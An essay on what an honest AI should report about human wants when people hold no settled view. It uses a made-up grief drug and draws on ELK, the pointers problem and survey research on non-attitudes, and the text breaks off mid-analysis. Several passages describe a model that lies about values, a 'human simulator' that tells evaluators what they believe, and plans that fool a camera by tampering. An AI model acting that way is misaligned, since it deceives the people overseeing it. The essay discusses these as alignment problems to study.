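# What an honest AI should say people want when they have no settled view

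## Asking an honest AI what people want

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. Part of the difficulty is telling a machine what people want. One proposal is instead to build a model that reliably reports what it believes, and then ask it what people want. Its answer is a want report, meaning a model's statement about what a person or group wants or intends. Such a report could guide the model's own actions, help people check another AI system, or inform a minister's decision.

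The proposal looks strongest where people already have a settled view and the model only has to find out what it is. On many questions, people don't have one. The situation may be new to everyone, people may disagree, or the same person may say yes to one wording and no to another that means the same thing. In these cases, it is far from obvious what an honest AI should say, even if it knows a great deal about people.

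### The case for asking

The usual alternative is to give a machine a specification to pursue, meaning a formal statement of which outcomes are good. Specifications tend to leave things out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early alignment researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagined a person whose mother is inside a burning building and who wishes for her to be farther from its centre. A literal-minded genie can grant the wish by throwing her out of the building. The person also wanted her alive and unburned, along with more conditions than anyone could finish listing. MIRI's technical agenda of 2017 concluded that writing out an operator's full intentions in machine-readable form is "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks".

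Both passages appear in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong that makes what may be the strongest case for asking an AI instead. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, already gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what its users meant, even when that differed from their literal words. The post argues that people could therefore soon ask a model whether an outcome is good or bad and use its answers as a working description of human values, about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement. GPT-4's successors are more capable, which strengthens the argument.

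Asking the AI a question also has practical advantages over writing a specification, which requires foreseeing every case. The person asking can wait until there is an actual plan, ask about it, and follow up if the reply sounds odd. They also don't need to define their words formally, because the model has learned how people use them from an enormous amount of human writing.

None of this works if the model knows one thing and says another. The 2023 post points out that a system that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent. Whether the system cares about those values is a further problem, which the post does not claim to solve. A model can also fail to say what it knows without any bad intent. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a language model that answers "seven years of bad luck" when asked what happens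 if you break a mirror, because text about broken mirrors often ends that way. The same model might well call the bad luck a superstition if asked directly whether it is real.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the standard illustration of why an honest AI would be useful. An AI system guards a diamond with machinery too complicated for its owners to follow, so they judge its plans by what a camera will show. Some plans end with the diamond gone but the camera still showing one. A model that correctly predicts the camera image must in some sense represent the tampering, so the owners would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there. An honest reply would let them reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describe similar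 uses on the company's Alignment Science Blog. An honest version of a model could help audit the original before release, or its assessments could help determine the rewards that the original receives in training.

Going from asking an AI about diamonds to asking it what people want assumes that people's judgements already exist. Yudkowsky wrote that a finite message could describe all the judgements a person would make, and the 2023 post takes him to mean that those judgements are, in essence, already in the person's brain. That is plausible for the burning building, because nobody has to work out whether they want their mother unharmed. But a model can only find judgements that already exist, and on some questions people have not made any yet.

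### Honest and truthful

An honest model is one whose statements match what it believes. A truthful model is one whose statements are true, whatever it believes. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give both words exact definitions. They treat a question as pointing to some variable Y in the world, and an answer as naming a value y for it. The answer is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if y is the value that the speaker's own picture of the world makes most probable:

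Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′

Here o is what the speaker has observed, and Pr_A is probability according to the speaker's own model. The test for honesty depends on the truth only through those observations.

Their example is a football referee who has to rule on offside and relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. If the linesmen wrongly signal offside and the referee believes them and gives it, his call is honest but untrue. A call is true but dishonest if the player is offside, the linesmen wrongly signal that he is not, and a bribed referee believes them but gives offside anyway.

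Friedl and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the best guesses of a capable enough agent with enough information are always correct, so its honest answers are exactly its truthful ones. Other definitions of honesty require less than a best guess. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe, so a system that never asserts anything counts as honest.

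Philosophers dispute whether machines have beliefs, but researchers use a working definition. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, defines a model's belief as its consistent internalisation of facts, which guides its answers. The testers take a proposition they know to be true or false, find out what the model states and what it believes about it, and compare the two. They also check that the model holds the belief consistently. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true.

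A model can appear honest by answering with what its human evaluators would believe instead of what it believes itself. Christiano and colleagues call such a model the human simulator. On questions that the evaluators judge correctly, it can give the same answers as an honest model, so feedback on answers alone cannot guarantee that training produces the honest one.

### When people have no settled view

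Suppose developers have overcome these problems and have a model that is honest, capable and well informed about people. Suppose also that a company releases a drug, invented for this example, that permanently removes grief. It is safe, one course is enough, and people who take it remember their dead as clearly as before but do not grieve for them. A health ministry asks the model whether people want the drug to be offered. Because the question is about offering the drug rather than taking it, people who would never take it also have a stake in the answer.

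An honest AI could easily say what people want if they had a settled view, meaning a preference that stays the same over time and across equivalent ways of asking. People may lack one for three quite different reasons.

The situation may be new to everyone. People formed their views about grief in a world where nobody could switch it off. Many believe that relieving suffering is good, and many also feel that they owe it to the dead to mourn them. In that world, these convictions seldom conflicted. *New circumstances, new values?* (Armstrong, 2017) describes a similar conflict. Hardly anyone objects to a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone they disagree with, and most people object to brainwashing. If a speaker ever became so persuasive that such a conversation amounted to brainwashing, neither conviction would determine which should give way.

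*Beyond the human training distribution*, another post on the same theme, describes an AI chief executive that makes semi-sentient teddy bears from human brain tissue, legally and to its shareholders' benefit. The scenario is meant to provoke the reaction "I need to think about this more, and I need more information". Many people would presumably respond to the grief drug the same way, and that response is sincere without being a yes or a no.

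People may also lack a settled view as a group because they disagree with each other. A widow who would take the drug tomorrow and a hospice chaplain who finds it monstrous can both be certain and keep the same view however the question is worded. Letting each person choose does not settle the dispute, because the chaplain may object to living in a society where grief is optional.

A person's answer may also depend on how the question is worded. Someone might support access to a treatment that ends the pain of bereavement, and an hour later oppose the sale of a drug that stops parents from mourning their children, though both descriptions fit the same product. *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*, a post on what an AI system needs to know about human values, discusses a proposal that in such cases the system should ask people how they would want it to ask.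 One objection in the post is that asking well already requires knowing a lot about what people care about. For example, "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is a pointless question unless there is a cat between the machine and the wall, and the machine has to know that people care about the cat to see that the question matters.

A commenter replied that one person can help another in this way without knowing in advance what the other would want on reflection. That seems right, so a system could start asking before it knows everything. But the question about how to ask also has to be worded somehow, and people's views on how to ask may be no more settled than their views on the drug.

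The grief drug case has all three problems at once, as real cases often do. Telling them apart still matters, because time and experience may settle a new question without resolving a disagreement. Counting how many people hold each view describes a disagreement fairly, unless many of them would switch sides if the question were reworded.

### What honesty leaves open

An honest speaker reports beliefs, and a belief must be about something. The referee's belief is about where a player was standing. When the ministry asks the model whether people want the drug to be offered, what is the model's belief about?

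The model might believe that most people have never considered the matter, that a friendly wording would get a majority today, that support would fall after a month of public argument, and that the recently bereaved differ from everyone else. It can report any of these beliefs honestly, but none is a belief about whether people want the drug offered until someone says which of these facts, if any, "people want the drug offered" refers to. Even if the model knew how every person would answer every wording, today and in ten years, it would still need to know which answers count. Likewise, it could know exactly what the widow and the chaplain each think and still be unable to report what "people" want until someone says how to combine their opposed views into one.

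Theorists of honest AI know about the gap but have mostly set it aside, reasonably, to work on more tractable problems. Friedl and colleagues assume that every question refers unambiguously to a variable that speaker and questioner share, and they close by asking what an honest answer could be if the variable matched nothing in the speaker's picture of the world. Christiano and colleagues consider only questions that are unambiguously about something "out there". They put "How good are the consequences of action A?" well outside their scope and leave "what do we want?" to people's future selves.

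Christiano and colleagues discuss one awkward case that resembles this one. Suppose people who think that miasma, a sort of bad air, causes flu ask an AI system that knows about viruses whether there was miasma at a party after which ten guests fell ill. If a virus was the cause, the system should intuitively say yes, because something real lies behind the pattern that these people explain by miasma. It should say no if someone poisoned the guests. They add that the boundaries are fuzzy, and that clarifying them would be a job for philosophy more than for machine learning.

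"Want" may work similarly. In ordinary cases, what people say, what they choose and what they would say after some thought all agree, so nobody needs to ask which of them the word refers to. With the grief drug, they can differ. The alignment literature offers limited help here. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on value alignment, found that most do not define values and rely heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in.

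### Two bad answers

The model could tell the ministry, "Yes, people want this to be offered." This answer might pass a test for honesty. If the question does have a definite meaning, and the model finds yes only slightly more probable than no, then yes is its best guess, and the definition from Friedl and colleagues requires only a best guess. (They note that one could ask for the speaker's degree of confidence instead, and that the definition would then have to change.) But the ministry would hear the same kind of sentence as "people want clean water" and would take it as a report of an existing demand. The answer leaves out the people who object, the wording that produced the yes, and the fact that many of those who said yes had first thought about the matter a minute earlier.

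The model could also answer "It depends." This is true, and the model surely believes it, but it would fit almost any other question the ministry might have asked. The ministry could make more use of an answer that said what it depends on: which wordings get which replies, who objects, and whether they object to the drug itself or only to its sale to people in the first week of mourning. "It depends" also leaves out whatever is settled. Presumably hardly anyone wants doctors to give the drug to patients in secret, and a model that knows this can say so without hedging.

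Christiano and colleagues require that a model never give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another it could have given. A model that knows what the answer to the ministry's question depends on, but replies only that it depends, fails this standard, even though it has said nothing false.

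## What the sentence "people want this" can mean

When someone says she wants a coffee, she would probably also say so in a survey, pay for one, and still want one after thinking it over, so nobody asks which of these she means. With the grief drug, some of these can be true and others false, so the health ministry has to decide which it is asking about. "People want this" has at least five possible meanings. For now, "people" will mean "most people", to set aside disagreement among them.

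### Five things the sentence can refer to

On the simplest reading, "people want this" refers to the *stated answer*, which is what people would say now to a particular question. "People want the drug offered" then means "most people would say yes if someone asked them this". Checking the claim requires knowing the whole elicitation procedure: the wording, the order of the questions, the options, and the information and time that people get. Changing the procedure changes the claim, and the new claim may be false even if the first is true.

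*Choice* is what people would do when their decision has consequences. Since the ministry asks about offering the drug, the relevant choice is something like a binding vote. Sales figures would be weaker evidence, because a widower might take the drug in a bad week and still vote to keep it off the market. Stated answers and choices are both current preferences, meaning what a person as they are now would say or choose.

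People also want the world to be a certain way. Parents want their children to be safe, and a convincing but false report that they are safe would not satisfy that want. On this reading, which one could call *valued things*, people want the drug offered if offering it would actually bring about more of what they care about, as they understand it. A poll cannot establish that, because people may be wrong about what the drug does.

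An *informed preference* is what people would say or choose if they knew the relevant facts but were otherwise the same. Someone still has to decide which facts are relevant. The trial results surely are, but a film of a father who feels nothing at his daughter's funeral is harder to classify.

Finally, a *reflective preference* is what people would want after a specified process of learning and thinking. It can differ from an informed preference because a year of thinking may change what people care about as well as what they know. Philosophers have built theories of idealised preference on this idea.

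Some definitions fall between these. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses one by the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Under his definition, Jill prefers x to y if she ranks x higher after thinking about everything she considers relevant to their value. She has to think more than a pollster allows, but she doesn't need to learn any new facts.

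The table applies the five candidates to the grief drug. All its findings are invented.

| What the sentence refers to | What would make it true | Invented finding | Do people want the drug offered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated answer | Most people would say yes now to one stated question | 58 per cent say yes to offering "a treatment that ends the pain of bereavement" | Yes |
| Choice | Most people would vote for it now in a binding referendum | 44 per cent would vote for it | No |
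| Valued things | Offering it would bring about more of what most people care about, as they think of it | Most people care above all that the bereaved go on loving their dead | Unclear, until someone says whether love without grief counts |
| Informed preference | Most people would say yes if they knew the trial results | 66 per cent would say yes | Yes |
| Reflective preference | Most people would want it offered after a year of reading, argument and meeting people who have taken it | 70 per cent would allow it, but only from a year after the death | Only with a waiting period |

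Everything in the third column can be true at once. A majority can say yes to a pollster and a different majority can vote no, because answering a pollster and voting are different acts. The findings contradict each other only when someone shortens each one to "people want it" or "people don't want it". If an AI did this, campaigners on opposite sides could each quote it accurately and leave the public with opposite impressions.

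Ordinary usage gives little support for treating one candidate as the real meaning of "want." A shopkeeper who says that people want umbrellas is talking about what they buy. A doctor treating an unconscious patient asks what the patient would have wanted if he had known about his condition. The ministry's reason for asking is a better guide. If it wants to know whether a law permitting the drug would survive a referendum, it should ask about votes. If it wants to avoid a decision that people will come to regret, the informed or reflective preference is more useful, though much harder to find out.

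### Wanting things that may not exist

The alignment researcher John Wentworth described a deeper difficulty with valued things in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). Suppose an AI system tries to learn what someone wants by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank the worlds. If one world contains a genocide that the pictures don't show, she won't rank it lower for that. If a few pictures include news coverage of mass graves, she ranks those worlds low, and the system may conclude that she wants genocides kept out of the news.

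She objects to the killing whether or not she hears about it. So it seems that the system should go by the real things she values and ignore her impressions of them. But Wentworth then asks what it should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts, which don't exist. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are.

Wentworth makes the problem precise with a textbook decision-maker, who chooses the action a that gives the highest value of

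E_H[u(X) | a]

Here X stands for the things in the person's own model of the world, u measures how much the person values each possible state of those things, and E_H is the average the person expects according to that model. Most of X consists of latent variables, which people infer rather than observe directly, such as whether a stranger's smile is sincere. An AI system that knows more than the person will predict the world badly if it adopts the person's model, but if it keeps its own model, the things that u depends on may not appear in it.

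Wentworth thinks some concepts avoid this trouble. "Tree" refers to a pattern found all over the Earth, and even an alien could discover it, because examining one tree reveals something about the next. Concepts such as "ghost" and "perpetual motion machine" correspond to nothing. The task is to find out which human concepts correspond to something in the world, and what that something is.

The grief drug raises both problems. Some people mourn partly because they believe the dead would otherwise feel forgotten. If the dead feel nothing, the wish to spare them this is about feelings that don't exist. A model that drops the wish and reports that the drug "harms nobody these people care about" has replaced their belief about the dead with its own assumption.

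Other people have no false beliefs, but their concepts are too coarse for the case. They want the bereaved to go on loving the dead. In their experience love and grief have always come together, so they have never had to decide whether grief is part of love or only a result of it. A well-informed model might represent separately how clearly a widow remembers her husband, how often she thinks of him, what she would give up to tend his grave, and how much his absence hurts. If the drug changes only how much his absence hurts, the ordinary concept of love doesn't determine whether what remains is still love.

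To talk to people, such a model has to translate its picture of the world into theirs, which loses detail. For example, a model might keep track of bacteria but talk to people who know only "sick" and "well". If a patient has unusual bacteria in her lungs that will never harm her, neither word conveys this, and the model would do better to describe the harmless bacteria. Similarly, a model could tell the ministry what the drug changes and what it leaves alone, and add that the public's idea of love doesn't cover the case.

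People may also care how the translation is done. After learning that there are no ghosts, one person might lose interest, and another might shift his concern to how the living remember the dead. The right translation depends on the person's values, so a developer can't settle it in advance with better translation rules.

### Why behaviour does not reveal what people value

A model may not be able to work out what people value by watching what they do. Wentworth argues that people care about strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect, so their choices can't show how much they care. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour is not enough to separate what the person wants from how poorly they pursue it.

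Take a widow who visits her husband's grave every Sunday. Let π be her policy, meaning a full account of what she would do in every situation. Let R be her reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how well it serves her goals. What connects the two is a planner p, which turns goals into behaviour and contains all her biases and lapses. Her behaviour is then

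p(R) = π

An observer who knows the policy π perfectly still has to split it into a planner p and a reward function R. Any reward function fits, because a planner can ignore R and produce π anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial.

The more striking cases come from particular pairs. On the sensible account, the widow loves her husband, values the visits and plans tolerably well. Now reverse the goal, so that she wants to neglect him, and reverse the planner too, so that she does whatever the ordinary planner would do for the opposite goal. In symbols, −p(R) = p(−R), and it follows that

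−p(−R) = p(R) = π

A widow who visits the grave every Sunday might want to stay away and reliably fail. She might also have no goals, only a planner that produces the visits, or she might be perfectly rational, with the sole goal at each moment of doing what she then does. Her behaviour would be the same in all three cases. Asking her doesn't help, at least not by itself, because what she says is also part of her behaviour, and each account predicts the same words.

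When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they show that choosing the simplest account doesn't pick out the sensible one. Any account that generates π needs about as much information as π itself. The account without goals is little more than π, so it is close to the shortest possible. The reversed account is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so it is only slightly longer.

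The sensible account is probably longer than it needs to be, because it has to include a judgement of how biased she is in every situation. In anchoring experiments, for example, irrelevant numbers change what people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's preferences would have to specify the size of each effect. The paper presents this last step as a conjecture supported by informal arguments. The result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since it is always possible to invent one in which the sensible account is the shortest.

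A mistake here could do serious harm. If a person could have any goal, then whatever an AI system does on her behalf, there is some possible goal for which the system's loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

Yet nobody seriously suspects the widow of wanting to stay away. Armstrong and Mindermann address this objection, noting that people routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The paper calls these normative assumptions and argues that they can't come from observation alone.

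This reply is good, and it fits what language models can do. Human writing is full of people explaining one another's behaviour, so a model trained on it can predict which explanations people would accept. But that is still a prediction about behaviour, and someone has to decide to treat those explanations as correct. Developers in effect do so when they train a model to interpret people as a thoughtful person would.

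The shared assumptions rule out the idea that the widow secretly wants to neglect her husband, but they don't settle why she might refuse the grief drug. She might be loyal to him, frightened of change, or so used to the pain that she can't picture life without it. Sensible people would give each of these explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence of such variation. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in other research the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values.

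The theorem does not apply to people's stated answers and choices. These are behaviour, so a model that predicts behaviour well already contains the information needed to report them. The problem arises with claims about what people value, or what they would want if they stopped making mistakes.

### Whether there is a true preference underneath

Economists have argued for years about correcting people's mistakes. Standard welfare economics judges policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences, which it assumes are consistent, but experiments show that they often aren't. In one, students who had just received a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students choosing between the mug and money valued it at $3.12. Many economists respond by treating inconsistent choices as errors and trying to reconstruct what people would have chosen without them. Richard Thaler and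 Cass Sunstein, who popularized this approach, describe the ideal as choice with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

Infante and colleagues call this an appeal to an "inner rational agent", a consistent chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and they doubt that such an agent exists. The two mug prices are inconsistent, but the experiment doesn't show whether one group asked too much or the other valued the mug too little.

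Their main argument concerns Joe, a cafeteria customer who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but also flawless reasoning, memory and self-control, and who knows everything about sugar and pleasure. If this knowledge doesn't determine which food is better for him overall, he breaks no rule of sound reasoning by taking the more prominent one. If rationality required him to always have a fixed ranking, he would have to make one up, and it would be odd to call the result Joe's hidden preference.

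They do accept that some choices are mistakes. Customers who misread a complicated tariff and pay more for the same electricity have gone wrong by their own standards. Electricity offers can be ranked objectively by price, but there is no such ranking for cake and fruit.

Hausman defended the idea of correcting preferences, while agreeing that people have no inner rational agent. In his version, Joe cares about his health and appearance in general and deeply regrets his sugar binges. Hausman argued that these facts are enough to show that Joe would choose fruit if he were rational. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answered that Joe regrets the cake when he is standing in front of a mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret having brought too little money to buy it. Joe's answer to which situation shows his true self might depend on where he was when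 asked.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, offers a more careful defence, in which a corrected preference is the one a person would have if her attitudes met certain requirements of consistency. That preference need not already exist in her mind, so the objection about psychology is much weaker. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, also finds this the more plausible way to understand corrected preferences, but points out that being required to choose an option doesn't make it the better one. If someone keeps changing her mind between a small flat near work and a large one near the countryside, consistency may require her to settle on one. But her desires may be too vague to make either flat better by her own standards.

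In such a case, what she wants is indeterminate, so no fact makes the claim true or false. An analyst who picks for her brings in some other value, such as health or caution. Thoma allows that there may be good reasons to do this, provided the analyst is open about it.

These arguments justify correcting some preferences but rule out doing so as a general policy. Suppose a man opposes the grief drug because he thinks it erases memories. Telling him that it doesn't is like pointing out the cheaper tariff, and a model can fairly report that his objection rests on an error. But if he supports the drug under one description and opposes it under another, he could become consistent by either supporting or opposing it under both. Unless something else he cares about favours one of these, a model that reports either as his true preference has made the choice for him.

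An approach by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel avoids this. Setting aside clear mistakes, it ranks two options if a person's choices between them agree across contexts, and otherwise leaves them unranked. Thoma presents this as one of two ways forward. The other is to fill the gaps openly with some further value. Thoma regards the choice between them as partly moral and political. A report of what people want that used Bernheim and Rangel's approach could state firmly that people don't want doctors to give the drug in secret, but could say much less about whether they want it on sale.

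### When the human answer is part of the fact

On a factual question, a model fails if it just repeats what people would say. Whether the diamond is still in its place doesn't depend on its owners' opinion. The human simulator predicts what the owners will see and conclude, and reports that conclusion instead of translating between its own picture of the world and theirs, so its report is wrong when the camera shows a false image.

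The same rule would not work for wants, because what people would say they want is sometimes the fact a model has to report. If the ministry is asking about stated answers, a model that refused to simulate people could not answer truthfully. For an informed preference, the fact is what the same people would say if they knew more, and today's answers are only evidence of it. For valued things, people's answers help to show what they mean by love or loyalty, and a model has no other source from which to learn this.

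A model that simulates the public is still different from a human simulator in Christiano and colleagues' sense, which reports whatever its evaluators believe. Suppose the evaluators are ministry officials who are sure that voters would back the drug. A human simulator would tell them they are right, which would be as much a failure as copying the evaluators was with the diamond. An honest model would tell them that only 44 per cent would vote for it, according to the invented figures above.

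The two kinds of model are much harder to tell apart when a person asks about herself. If a widow asks whether she wants the drug, she is both the evaluator and the person the answer is about. Her belief that she wants it is strong evidence that she does, and on some views it is part of wanting it. She could still be wrong about what she would choose next month, or what she would think if she knew more. A model's answer can contradict those predictions as it could any other factual claim, but there is much less justification for contradicting her about whether she wants the drug now.

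Tampering also works differently for wants. If someone tampers with the camera, the report about the diamond is false, because the diamond is gone whatever the image shows. But if a company advertises the grief drug until most people say yes, it has changed the fact being reported, and a model's report that a majority favours the drug is then true. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that this kind of manipulation could mean pushing people into situations where they act badly by the standard of their own goals. Applying that test requires knowing those goals, which can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

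## How people answer when they hold no settled view

A model can report people's answers accurately and still mislead the health ministry, because some of those people may have had no view until someone asked them and might say the opposite next week. Survey researchers have studied this kind of answer since the 1960s, and their methods can help a model distinguish such answers from settled views.

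### Answers with no view behind them

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse analysed a survey in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, only about 65% took the same side as they had two years earlier, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

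Converse found that people's first answer to a question predicted their third as well as their second answer did. If they had been gradually changing their minds, the first answer would have predicted the third less well, because their opinions would have had more time to drift. He concluded that some people hold a view and never change it, while the rest answer at random. This "black and white" model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity. It fitted the other questions less well, and Converse thought that a small group of people had really changed their minds on those.

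If a share s of people hold a fixed view and everyone else answers at random, the share who take the same side twice is

s + (1 − s)/2

Setting this equal to 13/20 gives s = 0.3. So of every thirteen people who repeated their answer, six had a view and seven gave the same answer by chance. The figure is rough because most questions fit the model only approximately, but it means that people who give the same answer twice may still have no view.

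When people answer a question they hold no view on, researchers call the answer a non-attitude. Unsteady answers could come from non-attitudes or from badly written questions, so Converse looked at people who had raised a subject themselves elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the standard question on that subject were much steadier, which suggests that the question worked for people who cared about the subject.

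George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. About a third of respondents took a side, according to *Vanity Fair* (2019), a University of Cincinnati news item. In one of the group's experiments, the share with an opinion fell from 24 to 4 per cent when people could answer that they hadn't thought much about the issue, as HuffPost recounts. Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, tested three invented issues and concluded that people answer largely because the interview pressures them to.

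HuffPost and the polling company YouGov later repeated the question online, with "unsure" as an option, and 15 per cent took a side. Other respondents read that President Obama wanted to repeal the act, and 39 per cent of Republicans disagreed with him, compared with 3 per cent of Democrats. When respondents read instead that Republicans in Congress wanted the repeal, 28 per cent of Democrats disagreed, compared with 4 per cent of Republicans.

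These people based their answers on the one clue they had, so a model that knew their politics could have predicted many of those answers. It could then have reported accurately that Republicans tend to oppose the repeal when they hear that Obama supports it. But those Republicans had no wish to keep the act, since they knew nothing about it. Their answers presumably expressed a real distrust of Obama rather than a view of the act. So predicting a person's answer correctly doesn't show that the person wants the outcome they chose.

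### Views that people form while answering

People have more to draw on when asked about the grief drug than about the Public Affairs Act, because most have lost someone or expect to. Someone who has never considered the drug can still put together an answer from whatever comes to mind. Psychologists call such an answer a constructed preference.

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the human ratings that developers use to train AI models, reviews the classic evidence. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people's choices between gambles can conflict with the prices they put on them. Someone might choose a likely small win over a long shot at a large one, then name a higher price for the long shot. This preference reversal makes it unclear which gamble the person prefers. People also choose differently when they read about a 90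 per cent survival rate than a 10 per cent mortality rate, although both describe the same outcome.

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller proposed a model of how people answer questions about politics. As Ghafouri and colleagues summarise it, people don't have a single true attitude on a political topic. They have many considerations, some favouring each side, and when asked a question they draw on whichever ones are on their mind.

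A simplified version with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a widow has ten considerations about the grief drug, six in favour and four against. A question brings three of them to mind at random, and she goes with the majority. She will say yes two times in three, without ever changing her mind. If the question always reminds her of her sleepless nights, which count in favour, and the other two considerations still come at random, she says yes 83 per cent of the time. If it always reminds her instead of her fear of becoming a stranger to her husband's memory, she says yes 42 per cent of the time, and neither question has to contain anything false.

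People also change their answers even when the wording stays the same. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as years on the waiting list and years of life they stood to gain. The researchers repeated six of the dilemmas in up to ten sessions over two weeks, shuffling the patients' positions and the order of their details. They measured stability as the share of times a person picked the patient they picked more often.

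In the larger study, which analysed 52 people, average stability was at least 99 per cent on the three dilemmas where nearly everyone agreed and between 86 and 88 per cent on the three contested ones. Even the contested answers were far more stable than guesses, since someone who tossed a coin twenty times would score about 59 per cent by this measure. Only five people were perfectly stable on all six dilemmas.

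Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. People took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, and when a screen asked them to confirm a choice, they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each detail. On the contested dilemmas, people switched more often when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores. They may have been nearly indifferent, and if so, "she finds it a close call" would be a complete and honest report of what one of them wants.

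The differences between sessions extended beyond the repeated dilemmas. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Predictions for the same person in different sessions matched on about 80 per cent of pairs, compared with about 73 per cent for two different people. Because of fitting errors, even someone who followed a perfectly consistent rule would have matched on only about 89 per cent. The samples were small and mostly American, and the participants had no stake in the outcome, so doctors or patients might answer more or less consistently.

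### Sorting the answers

Ghafouri and colleagues argue for checking whether people's answers are preferences at all before combining them. A single answer can't show whether it came from a preference or from the conditions under which the question was asked, including its timing, wording, order and instructions. They recommend varying these conditions and seeing whether the answer stays the same.

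Answers can be sorted into four categories. A non-attitude carries no information about what someone values, a constructed preference carries some, and a genuine preference carries the most, though it may be only half formed. A measurement artefact is an answer that went wrong because of the task, for instance because the person misread the question. The table uses invented respondents to show what an honest model could report in each case.

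| Category | Invented answer about the grief drug | What the model could honestly report |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A man says yes in March and no in April, and has no reason for either | He has no view, and belongs on neither side of the count |
| Constructed preference | A woman says yes when the question mentions sleepless nights, and no when it mentions her late mother | Both answers, the wording that produced each, and that both things matter to her |
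| Measurement artefact | A man says no because he took "offered" to mean "compulsory" | Nothing yet about what he wants, because someone has to ask him again |
| Genuine preference | A chaplain says no in every month and every wording | He doesn't want the drug offered |

Non-attitudes and constructed preferences are hard to tell apart in practice. Ghafouri and colleagues separate them mainly by subject matter. They call an unstable answer a non-attitude if the subject gives people nothing to have a preference about. By that standard, almost no answer about the grief drug would be a non-attitude, although some people's answers might reflect no more of a view than answers about the Public Affairs Act did. The researchers acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical from outside. A model that can't distinguish the two should report that the person's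 answers vary and that the reason is unclear.

### What the tests found

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for cases where one person had scored very similar material twice. In PRISM, people scored replies from AI systems, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. The researchers called a pair of scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 out of 683 pairs in PRISM and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms. The AI's replies were identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, so people may have had good reason to score the others differently.

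To compare people's scores over time, the researchers kept the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the reply and the AI model stayed the same. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unformed preference. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that reply as either balanced or evasive.

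The researchers selected these 44 cases because the scores differed, so the results don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. They classified all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. This is unsurprising, because the classification relied partly on their earlier judgement that nobody could plausibly hold a preference about such exchanges.

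The test of wording used seven pairs of requests from PluriHarms. The researchers considered three of the pairs equivalent. For those, 71 per cent of people's paired scores were within 15 points and 17 per cent were more than 30 apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. In each of the other four pairs, one request was supposed to be worse, but in 8 per cent of paired scores, people clearly rated the other one as worse. Ghafouri and colleagues also define a test of order, which would swap the positions of the same two options, but they did not run it on either dataset.

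They then examined whether inconsistent people change the overall verdict. Nobody in PluriHarms scored the same request twice, so this analysis needed a different measure of inconsistency. The researchers grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme

inconsistency = (variance of the person's scores within the theme) / (expected variance in a random set of the person's scores)

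with the random set containing as many scores as the theme. A ratio well below 1 means that the person scores requests on one theme alike. A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme says little about the person's scores.

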